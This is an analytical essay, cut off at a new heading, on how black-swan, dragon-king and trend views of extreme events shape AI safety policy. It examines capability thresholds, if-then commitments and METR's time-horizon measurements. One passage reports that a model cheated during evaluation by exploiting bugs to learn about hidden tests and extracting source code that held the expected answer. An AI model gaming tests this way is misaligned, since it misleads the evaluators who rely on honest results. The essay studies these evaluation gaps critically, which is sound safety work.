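# Black swans, dragon kings and trends: how views of extreme events support different AI safety policies

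## Black swans, dragon kings and trends: three views of extreme events

Some disasters come at the end of a trend that anyone could have plotted. Others, which writers on risk call dragon kings, grow out of a process that feeds on itself, as a bank run does, and may show signs of strain first. A third kind, called black swans, are events that the people they hit had not thought possible. People who expect that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe disagree about which kind it would be. A *framing* is a view of what kind of event an AI catastrophe would be, and therefore of how far anyone can foresee it.

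A government would act differently depending on which view of extreme events it held. Suppose that, some years from now, AI systems break into the computers that run electricity grids and bank payments in several countries, and both stay down for two weeks.

On one account, testers had seen the attack coming. Each new generation of AI systems had carried out longer break-ins in the laboratory than the last. The results closely followed a rising trend line, and the attack came roughly when that line reached the level of skill needed for such an attack. A government that believes this account wants regular tests and a rule that brings in protections when the results reach an agreed level.

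On another account, the line was irrelevant. AI-assisted break-ins stayed small for years, until the systems began to use each captured machine to find weaknesses in others, so that every break-in made the next one easier. A government that believes this funds monitoring for this feedback loop and ways to interrupt it. The monitoring checks whether break-ins are coming closer together and whether each one now sets off more than one other.

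Alternatively, the failure may have had a cause nobody had imagined. Perhaps two companies' AI agents, built for unrelated jobs, interacted in a way that no test had covered, and a commission of inquiry later explained why this was bound to happen. Neither the tests nor the loop monitors would have detected it, but spare transformers, manual switches and a supply of cash would have helped.

The damage is the same each time. Only the beliefs about what came before it differ, and they send the money to different places.

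### Black swans

Europeans assumed that all swans were white until they reached Australia and saw a black one. That one sighting ended a belief that millions of earlier sightings had supported. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, uses the story in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan* (2007), and defines a black swan as an event with three features. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. Afterwards, people concoct explanations that make it look predictable. His examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the spread of the internet and the market crash of 1987.

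The first mark doesn't specify whose past counts. Taleb holds that a black swan is always relative to an observer, and he considers the search for an "objective Black Swan" the most severe misreading of his idea. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the men who carried them out. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) makes the same point with the slaughter of a turkey, which is a black swan for the turkey but a white swan for the butcher. The turkey has a lifetime of data, and each daily feeding has strengthened the case for expecting food the next day.

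Whether an event is a black swan to the same people can also change as they learn more. In 2012, researchers discovered evidence of a huge burst of solar particles in AD 774. According to *Extreme solar events* (2022), such a burst would have qualified as a black swan if it had come in 2002. After the discovery it no longer would have, because researchers knew that such bursts were possible.

For AI, this means that a disaster could be a black swan for a minister even if the engineers who tested the system knew about the risk. Sharing what the engineers know would prevent some of these surprises. But the strong form of the black-swan view holds that the catastrophe will come in a way that nobody's model includes, so trying to forecast it is largely wasted effort.

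Not everyone accepts that whether an event is a black swan has to depend on the observer. *Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) proposes a numerical measure of how surprising a large event is and uses it to classify events as white, grey or black. Measured by casualties, the First World War and the 2001 attacks are black. The 1987 crash, which is on Taleb's own list, is only grey. The measure still has to assume some observer, presumably one who knows the record of past events and little else, so it is probably best read as a judgement of what one well-informed person should have found surprising.

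### Fat tails and power laws

Much of the confusion about black swans comes from mixing them up with a statistical idea, the *fat tail*. The tail of a distribution holds its rare, large values. In a thin-tailed quantity such as height, no single case matters much. Taleb points out that if two strangers' heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely combination is 2.05 metres each. Wealth has a fat tail, so one extreme case can outweigh all the others together. If two strangers have $36 million between them, most likely one has about $35,999,000 and the other has about $1,000.

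The standard mathematical form of a fat tail is a power law. For large sizes, the chance of exceeding a size *x* falls as a fixed power of *x*:

$$P(X > x) \approx C\,x^{-\alpha}$$

Each doubling of the size therefore divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, $2^{\alpha}$, however large the size already is. In Taleb's illustration, 1 person in 250 is richer than $2 million, 1 in 1,000 is richer than $4 million and 1 in 4,000 is richer than $8 million. Each doubling of wealth divides the proportion by four, so α is 2. The same rule gives 1 in 16,000 above $16 million and 1 in 64,000 above $32 million. A lower α means a fatter tail.

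Under a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the average by more than three standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) is 0.00135, and the chance of exceeding it by more than six is about one in a billion. Exceeding three twice is therefore about 1,800 times more likely than exceeding six once, so a very bad total is much more likely to come from several pieces of bad luck than from one. In the wealth example, by contrast, picking one person with more than $32 million is 4,000 times more likely than picking two in a row with more than $16 million each.

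Black swans are a matter of missing knowledge, and Taleb is emphatic that they are "not about fat tails". A fat tail does, however, make the missing knowledge harder to get and its absence more harmful. A record without extreme deviations never proves that a tail is thin, though one enormous deviation is enough to rule a thin tail out. Argentina's stock market looked less risky than it was until 12 August 2019, when a single day's fall gave anyone who had fitted a distribution to its returns reason to assume a fatter tail.

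### Dragon kings

Power laws appear in many fields. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, the physicist Didier Sornette (2009) finds them in the sizes of Californian earthquakes, forest fires, wars, health bills and the daily moves of the Dow Jones index. The usual inference is that if small and giant events lie on one curve, one process presumably produces them all. A great earthquake would then be a small earthquake that did not stop, and nobody could warn of it because nothing would distinguish it at the start.

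In *Dragon-kings*, Sornette and Ouillon (2012) argue that some extreme events, which they call dragon kings, do not belong to the same population as the other events. They hypothesize that dragon kings come from amplifying mechanisms that are not fully active in the other events. "King" refers to monarchs whose fortunes are far larger than the wealth distribution of their subjects would predict, and "dragon" refers to a different kind of animal altogether.

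Paris is a harmless example of a dragon king. The sizes of other French cities follow a power law, but Paris is several times too big to fit it, which Sornette attributes to centuries of centralised government. Breaking materials are a more worrying example. In a composite under constant stress, tiny cracks emit bursts of sound whose energies follow a power law. Then one crack grows uncontrollably, and the final break releases many times the energy of the largest earlier burst.

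Sornette and Ouillon describe an experiment by Osorio and colleagues that is perhaps the clearest sign that such a mechanism can switch on. The researchers gave rats a drug that causes seizures. In nine rats on low doses, seizure energies followed a power law. In nineteen rats on the highest tolerable doses, at which parts of the brain interact more strongly, the power law still held for most seizures, but there was also a group of seizures too large to fit it.

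Sornette's teaching example is a market crash. Suppose that a stock index loses 10% on each of three successive days. On the Nasdaq composite, an American share index, a one-day fall of 10% happens about once in four years. A year has about 250 trading days, so the chance on any given day is about 1 in 1,000. If the three falls are independent, as three throws of a die are, the chance of all three is

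$$\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

and at 250 trading days a year one would wait roughly four million years to see it. Yet markets around the world have had many crashes of that size or larger within a few decades.

The mistake is to assume that the daily falls are independent. In a crash, Monday's fall helps to cause Tuesday's, because people who bought with borrowed money have to sell, and others sell when they see prices dropping. Even partial dependence can change the answer greatly. If each 10% fall raised the chance of another on the next day from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3, the probability of three in a row would be 1 in 9,000, or about once in 36 years.

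Analysts who study returns one day at a time miss this. As Sornette puts it, "by cutting the mammoth in pieces, we only observe mice". He looked instead at drawdowns, which are whole runs of losses. Several of the Nasdaq's drawdowns fell well outside the curve that fitted the others, and they matched known crashes, such as the one that ended the technology bubble in April 2000.

The example decisively refutes the claim that the losses were independent, but it is weaker support for the rest of the theory. A market that alternates between calm and nervous periods would also have clustered losses, without any special mechanism behind the largest ones. Dependence among the losses also gives an investor no warning before the first day. Sornette and Ouillon themselves call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data on extremes are so scarce.

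Sornette meant the dragon-king idea as an attack on Taleb. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, present it as a frontal refutation of the claim that black swans characterise most systems, and Sornette and Ouillon think the black-swan view is dangerous because nobody can be responsible for a pure surprise. But the black swans they attack are rare events in the tail of a power law, which give no warning because they differ from smaller events only in size. Taleb calls those events grey swans, and he defines black swans by what somebody does not know. So the two sides are partly arguing about different things. An event can have a distinct mechanism that an expert could diagnose and still be a black swan for everyone who was not looking for it. The crash of October 1987 is a black swan in Taleb's prologue, a grey swan in *Quantifying the Unexpected*, and a dragon king in Sornette's analysis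 of drawdowns.

In the dragon-king view, an AI catastrophe would come from an amplifying mechanism that was absent or weak before. The usual candidate is a *feedback loop*, a process whose output speeds up the process itself, such as AI systems that help to build better AI systems. This kind of mechanism may produce warning signs before it runs away. *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (Sornette, 2026) suggests checking whether a system reacts disproportionately to each new shock and whether the effects take longer to die down than they used to.

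### Trends, and what they are trends in

Sornette also argues that simple extrapolation is insufficient, because forecasters need to detect when the underlying mechanism has changed. The *trend framing* assumes that, for AI, the mechanism will not change, or at least not before the danger is visible. On this framing, dangerous capabilities arrive through continuing, measurable growth, so people can track their approach. Those who hold it must believe that a relevant measure exists and that it moves regularly enough to project some distance ahead. They must also be able to recognise the dangerous level before a system reaches it. They need not believe that progress is slow, because an exponential curve can be projected as well as a straight line if it keeps its shape.

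One such measure is the *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks an AI model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans. It measures capability, or what a system can do in a test. Harm in the world also requires access, a motive or an accident, and defences that fail, so it can follow a very different path from capability.

Suppose that an attack takes twenty steps in a row, and that a system has the same independent chance of getting each step right. At 80% per step, the whole attack works about 1% of the time. At 90% it works 12% of the time, at 95% it works 36% of the time, and at 99% it works 82% of the time. Per-step reliability has risen by less than a quarter, but the attack has gone from rarely working to usually working. Someone who tracked only successful attacks would have seen almost none at first and then many, even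 if per-step reliability had improved gradually.

Fat tails also make records of past harm a poor guide. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) recalls that financial data from the 1980s onwards were so calm that the period was called "the great moderation". Meanwhile, financial firms were growing more dependent on one another, and in 2008 they fell together. A government that waited for a trend in AI harm might similarly record many small incidents and then face one that does more harm than all of them combined. The trend framing is therefore most plausible as a claim about capability, and drawing conclusions about harm from it requires a second argument that connects the two.

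Grey swans fit none of the three framings. Taleb defines a grey swan as a large deviation that is consequential and very rare but consistent with the statistics. An example is a flood of a size that a river reaches once in 500 years on average. Hydrologists can estimate how often such a flood comes, so it isn't a black swan, which by definition lies outside their model. It comes from the same rain as smaller floods, so it lacks the separate mechanism of a dragon king and any symptoms that might go with one. It also isn't the result of a steady trend, and it could come in any year. Whether an event is a grey swan also depends on the observer, since the same flood would be a black swan to a planner with a thin-tailed model.

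"Grey swan" also has a looser, popular sense. An article on the technology site Stuff, first published in The Conversation, uses the phrase for dangers that people can see coming but do not prepare for. Its examples include the COVID pandemic and, for AI, a court ruling on copyright that forces companies to stop developing their models. This sense describes a failure to prepare, so it could apply to almost any kind of event.

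### Four questions about a policy

A label such as "black swan" or "dragon king" is useful to a government mainly because it indicates what the government can rely on. Four questions show what that is for any policy.

1. Is there a measurable sign before the harm?
2. Is the lead time longer than the response time?
3. Does acting on the measurement lower the risk?
4. Can society recover if the policy fails?

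*Lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the harm. *Response time* is the time it takes to put protections in place once people have accepted the warning. A sign that nobody believes until after the harm isn't usable, so its lead time is zero. Fast growth makes it harder to respond in time. If a capability doubles every six months and the protections take a year to build, work on them has to begin when the capability is at a quarter of the dangerous level, when many people will reasonably think the alarm is premature.

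The third question is easy to forget because measuring something feels like progress. Taleb's prologue gives a good example. After the First World War, the French built the Maginot Line along the route of the previous German invasion, and Hitler's army went around it. The French had studied the danger and acted in good time, but the risk remained because their enemy could see the wall too. Similarly, AI developers could train systems to do well on a safety test without reducing the danger the test was meant to track.

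A policy *depends on* a framing when it needs an answer that only that framing supplies. For example, a rule that brings in protections when an AI system reaches a certain test score needs a warning sign and time to act. It depends on the trend framing, in which scores approach the threshold in steps small enough to catch. A dragon king may also give a sign, but probably a different one, and perhaps too late. A stockpile of spare electrical transformers needs no warning, so it does not depend on any of the framings for foresight. It depends heavily on the fourth question instead, because there must still be people to install them.

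Flood defence illustrates the test. Suppose a town lies on a river downstream of an earth dam. Snowmelt raises the river every spring, and gauges in the hills detect the crest two days before it reaches the town. Evacuation takes one day. The town therefore has a warning sign and enough time to act on it, evacuating the low streets saves lives, and the town dries out afterwards. Gauges and sirens are a sound policy as long as floods come as steadily rising water.

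An earth dam can also fail because of a leak. Water seeping through the dam carries soil with it, which widens the channel and lets more water through. If that loop runs away, the size of the flood doesn't depend on the snowmelt, and the river gauges read normal until the flood reaches them. Inspectors who check the dam for muddy seepage may catch the process early enough to lower the reservoir. If they catch it late, they may have only a few hours, which is too little time for an evacuation that needs a day, even though they detected the problem before the dam failed.

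In the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb cites the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. He argues that if people had expected it, fewer would have lived in the areas it hit, and there would have been a warning system. The earthquake that preceded the wave was, in a sense, a sign. But the first question is whether particular people could see a sign with the instruments they had, and most towns on that coast could not. Houses on high ground would have protected their owners even without a warning.

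Whether people can predict an event is a separate question from whether they can recover from it. Predictability depends on what people know before the event, while recovery depends on what they have left to rebuild with afterwards. The engineers of a new reservoir know years ahead when the valley behind the dam will fill, but the village at the bottom is still lost permanently. A cloudburst that every forecaster missed may flood three hundred cellars that are dry again within days.

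*The Precautionary Principle* separates how predictable an event is from whether we could recover from it. It assigns ordinary risk management to bounded gains and losses with known probabilities, and reserves its strictest rule for potential global harm, especially irreversible harm, "whether probabilities are uncertain or known". Whether that rule is right depends on an argument about *ruin*, a loss from which the affected system cannot recover. That argument has problems, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. We can't infer that an event will destroy us because it will surprise us, or that we can survive it because we can track it. The imagined attack on grids and payments was recoverable in every account of how it came about, including the one in which nobody had foreseen it. If it had killed everyone, it would have been irrecoverable in every account, including the one in which testers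 had plotted its approach for years.

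## If-then commitments and capability thresholds: what they assume about steady progress

The policy that best fits the trend framing is to test AI models as they improve and add protections when the results reach a dangerous level. An *if-then commitment* is a promise that if a model has a stated capability, work will stop unless stated protections are in place. The level of ability that triggers the promise is a *capability threshold*, which some writers call a tripwire. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank.

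Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of them want to. A model that gave that expertise to anyone who asked would remove the protection that comes from its scarcity.

The "if" is that the model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep experience in the field.

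The "then" has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, well enough that a terrorist group is highly unlikely to get them. Both parts are necessary because someone with the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

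If these protections aren't ready, the delay clause requires the developer not to deploy the model or even store it. In practice this probably means stopping development when tests show that the threshold is near, because it makes little sense to train a model that would have to be deleted. For models far from the threshold, the developer only has to run the tests.

For such a promise to prevent a catastrophe, four things have to be true:

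1. Testers can measure the capability before anyone does harm with it.
2. The capability doesn't jump far between one test and the next.
3. Developers can get the protections ready in time.
4. Developers keep the promise, even when it is expensive.

### Why a tripwire needs a limit on growth

None of these premises contains a date, which supporters see as a large part of the appeal. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year can agree to the same promise as someone who expects it never, since the sceptic expects the promise to require little more than testing. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, says that thresholds let people sidestep the dispute about how fast AI will advance. On this view, thresholds set out what to do if a capability appears,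 without forecasting when it will.

This is right about dates, but a tripwire has to be some distance from the danger, and how far depends on how fast the danger approaches. A smoke detector, for example, works because most house fires take some minutes to spread, and it would be no use against a gas explosion.

The arithmetic is simple if a capability grows exponentially. Let *d* be its doubling time, *H* its present level and *T* the threshold. The time until the capability reaches the threshold is

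$$t = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{H}\right)$$

The time horizon can serve as the measure. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If danger began at 160 hours (four working weeks), a figure chosen only for illustration, it would be 3.74 doublings away. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 88.6 days from models released since 2024, 130.8 days from models since 2023, and 196.5 days from the whole series since 2019. At those rates, the time horizon would reach 160 hours about 331, 489 or 734 days after the model's release, which is around New Year 2027, in June 2027 or in February 2028.

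A tripwire spares people from having to choose among those dates. But suppose that the developer sets an alarm *k* doublings below the danger level, at $T/2^k$. In the worst case, the capability passes the alarm level just after a test. The developer learns of this at the next test, *I* days later, and then needs *R* days to build the protections. Growth continues in the meantime, so the protections are ready before the danger only if

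$$k \times d > I + R$$

Defenders of tripwires are correct in the sense that this formula doesn't include the present level *H* or a calendar date. But it does include the doubling time, and the relevant doubling time is the one after the alarm, which may differ from the one in the historical data.

Suppose a developer tests its models every 90 days and needs 180 days to build protections. The table gives the highest alarm level that still leaves enough time to build them, as a share of the danger level and in hours for the 160-hour example. The last column shows the levels for a developer that stops improving its models as soon as the alarm goes off.

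| Doubling time | Highest alarm level if development continues | Highest alarm level if development stops |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 12% (19 hours) | 49% (79 hours) |
| 130.8 days | 24% (38 hours) | 62% (99 hours) |
| 196.5 days | 39% (62 hours) | 73% (116 hours) |

The alarm must be set at about one eighth of the danger level if progress follows the fast trend, while about two fifths is enough for the slow trend. Karnofsky allows for such a buffer, with protections starting when tests suggest that the threshold is near, but how large it should be depends on the growth rate, which people dispute.

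Underestimating the rate of progress is more dangerous than overestimating it. A developer that trusts the slow trend would put its alarm at 62 hours. If the fast trend is correct, capability will reach the danger level only 122 days after the alarm, and in the worst case the protections will come about five months late. A developer that trusts the fast trend when the slow one is correct gets roughly 600 days' notice for work that needs 270. The early alarm wastes money and probably reduces the developer's credibility, but it doesn't cause deaths.

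The last column shows the effect of the delay clause. If a developer stops at the alarm, its models don't improve while it builds the protections, so the response time drops out of the formula and only the interval between tests remains. A developer that can be trusted to stop therefore needs to know less about the future. It still needs a limit on growth between tests, and stopping doesn't prevent a rival's models from improving.

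The developer needs an upper limit on how far a capability can rise before the next test and, if work continues, before the protections are ready. The growth needn't be exponential, or even smooth, but without an upper limit no alarm level would be low enough. If the capability could rise by a factor of 50 in that time, the alarm would have to be set below one fiftieth of the danger level.

### How METR measures time horizons

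METR's time-horizon chart is probably the best-known evidence that such a limit exists. According to a review on the site emptysqua.re, METR paid people to attempt a set of tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and gave them up to eight hours. It defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks, without a time limit, to twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025.

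For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success changes with the time a task takes humans. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes humans 12 hours, not that the model works for 12 hours. In the original study, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every seven months.

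The January revision, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. The task set is weakest at the top of its range, where only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just 5 of those and estimated the rest.

The revision also showed that the trend depends on the choice of tasks. For mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

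Still, the doubling time has been more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for the many people who failed at the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

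This matters less for the size of the buffer, which depends on the doubling time, than for knowing whether a model has reached the alarm. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or 106 days on the fast trend, which is longer than the interval between tests in the example. (The two errors would cancel if the developer had also chosen the danger level from METR's scale, but not if it chose 160 hours because that is a month of real work.) ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. If so, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

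Treating every doubling as an equal step is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

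A model that improves at a steady pace would cross that flat stretch quickly, and its horizon would seem to jump. GPT-4 started at under four minutes in METR's revised figures, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from crossing it. That would be a reason to expect slower doublings at longer horizons. A similar flat stretch just below a danger level would be a risk for threshold policies, because a model would pass through several doublings of buffer very quickly, and nobody could detect the stretch without having tested tasks of that length.

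### When the models reached the end of the scale

By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models' abilities. On 14 January, Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15. Extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given a little less than 20. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was then about 12 hours, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

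She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. Because so few tasks were still hard for the model, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the fast trend, the first formula gives 436 days to reach the 160-hour level from the low end of that interval and 113 days from the high end.

The effect on a tripwire is worse, because all the alarm levels in the middle column of the table (19, 38 and 62 hours) lie inside that one confidence interval. A developer could not say with confidence whether the model had passed any of them. A cautious developer would have to act on the upper end of the interval, while one under commercial pressure could use the middle to justify continuing, and both could truthfully say they were following the test results.

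Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are slow and expensive to make. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that the tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, cautions that a model may be measured some time after its release or not at all. When Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* consulted METR's data on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May. For anyone who relied on that page alone, the test interval in the formula would have been at least 150 days, which is long enough for the capability to more than triple on the fast trend.

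In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

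The new tasks also test judgement, and there the models did much worse. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a single time horizon is a poor measure for some thresholds. It may overstate how near models are to running AI research on their own, which involves choosing directions that take months to prove right or wrong. Progress on tasks with automatic checks is probably the better guide to how well models can break into computers, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked.

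### Faster growth and unreleased models

Even a perfect measurement of past growth wouldn't guarantee how fast growth will be over the next 270 days. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

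The index and the time horizon are different measures, so a given change in one need not produce the same change in the other. But if horizon growth sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 130.8 days would fall to 69, and the highest safe alarm level would fall from about a quarter of the danger level to about one fifteenth. An alarm set correctly for the slower pace would then be too high. In the 160-hour example, the highest safe level would be under 11 hours, which is less than the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

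The acceleration was hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one step up, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. He argues that Anthropic's internal models show this view to be wrong. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If outside testers see only the models that a company chooses to release, the formula should use the time between outside tests of the company's best model, which can be much longer than the time between published tests.

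Access before release helps, but it can be brief. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had 10 business days of access and used five tasks. METR said its work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Advocates of thresholds know that automating AI research could break the assumption of bounded growth. Painter regards this automation as the more important turning point because, once it happens, it is hard to put an upper limit on how fast progress will go, and so no other dangerous capability can be confidently ruled out. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) includes it among six proposed tripwires, along with help with weapons, cyberattacks and mass persuasion.

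This is a sensible answer, but it makes the threshold for automated research much harder to set than the rest. Developers can set a threshold for weapons advice by assuming that growth stays within known limits. The threshold for automated research has to trigger before growth exceeds those limits, so developers must set it using data from a period when the feedback loop was still weak. If they set it too high, every other threshold may be too high as well.

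### From a test score to harm

The tests that developers can run are usually much easier than the act they worry about. For the weapons example, the ideal experiment would recruit capable people without expertise, give half of them the AI model, and count how many in each group produced and released a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to do laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the most common tests in 2024 were simpler, such as checking whether the model could answer questions about biology.

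If a model can't answer the questions on an easy test, it presumably can't guide an amateur through the whole process, but if it passes, the developer learns very little. Painter points out that safety arguments of this kind depend on the model's inability, and that they were becoming harder to make for almost every danger. METR had spent months writing research tasks that would fill a human expert's working day, and the models soon did roughly as well on them as the experts had in their first two hours.

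Karnofsky's proposed solution is the *limit eval*, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Passing would still not prove that the model could raise the risk in the real world, but Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that it could, because they would have no practical way left to find out. That seems right, but it means that a model crosses the threshold when tests can no longer rule out the danger, which may be well before the model is dangerous. A sceptical manager or minister will notice that nobody has demonstrated any danger.

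Evidence from real work suggests that the gap between tests and practice can be wide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These rates suggest a 50% horizon of around three hours or less on this work in October. A model from February had already reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks.

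In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems and badly mislead people about messy ones. He also argues that the gap between benchmark results and performance on messy problems is growing, because the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations had predicted. He has a strong case about the size of the gap, but OpenAI's figures give less support to his claim that it is growing, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

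It isn't obvious which kind of number a safety threshold should use. An attacker's work is messy too, which favours the lower number. But an attacker may be able to try repeatedly and may need only one success, whereas a company that wants to hand work to an agent without checking it needs reliability. If an AI system has a 50% chance of success at each independent attempt, and failures go unnoticed and set the attacker back little, five attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time.

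Defences also affect how much harm a capability does. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very good at fraud. After early cases, banks might spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and prevent most of the damage. He therefore leaves such capabilities off his list and looks for threats that could do more than $10 billion or $100 billion of damage even after society has reacted. In the weapons case, restrictions on DNA synthesis might stop even a would-be attacker with excellent advice.

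A test can also miss abilities the model already has, which a different prompt, further training or better tools may bring out. If testers underestimate a model by a factor of two, they lose one doubling of buffer, or 88.6 days on the fast trend. Improvements in how people use a model have the same effect, and they can happen after its release, when there is no new model to trigger another test. Karnofsky recommends that experienced researchers try hard to get the best performance out of the model, but he accepts that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

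Errors in the other direction occur when a model has memorised similar problems, or when it cheats. METR (2026) began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests, and on one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Counting these runs as failures may understate what the model can do, while counting them as successes measures something other than the intended skill. Getting around the rules of a computer system is also an ability that some thresholds are supposed to detect.

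Vague wording makes these problems worse. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects complaints that companies define thresholds so loosely, with phrases such as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance", that reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model has reached one. He proposes that standards bodies draw up a shared list of precursory capabilities, which are the component skills that a dangerous capability requires, and that companies test for them. This would set alarms further from the danger, as the second formula requires, but only works if the components appear before the dangerous capability and in a recognisable order.

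### Being ready, and keeping the promise

The 180 days in the example are more than some protections need. But Karnofsky intends if-then commitments for protections that are costly or slow to build, since a developer can adopt quick and cheap ones as soon as a risk seems plausible. The policy therefore applies mainly where the response time is long. In one of his main cases, the response time was also unknown. He wrote in 2024 that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably was an unsolved problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any particular time. When nobody knows how to build a protection, nobody can show that a buffer is large enough, so only the delay clause helps.

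Thresholds can at least make developers start work on protections earlier. Painter says that companies with such policies hired people and put resources into security and safety because managers saw that a lack of protections could one day delay their next model. He doesn't think they would have done so otherwise. He also says that some companies had reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and that smaller firms worry strong security might require them to stop their research and put their entire staff on it.

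A company would be most tempted to break its promise just when the promise mattered, because the delay clause would require it to stop as its model became more capable than anything it had sold before, possibly while competitors continued. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he thinks regulation and probably international coordination will be necessary. In the meantime, the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that a company could include an escape clause that frees it from the commitment if a developer that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model.

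The escape clause has a reasonable purpose, because a careful company that stops may only give the lead to a careless one. But if a company may have to keep going after its alarm, the formula must include the response time again. The company then can't rely on the higher alarm levels in the table's last column. It needs the lower ones, and setting those requires knowing how fast the capability will grow.

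## How capability thresholds worked when AI systems reached them

OpenAI's threshold policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), states that the company's best models in April 2025 could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Less than seventeen months later, OpenAI released a model that had reached the policy's highest level for cyberattacks. Events in 2025 and 2026 therefore give the first real evidence about the assumptions behind threshold policies: that testers can measure a capability before it does harm, that capabilities don't jump far between tests, that protections are ready in time, and that developers keep their promises.

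### What the published policies share

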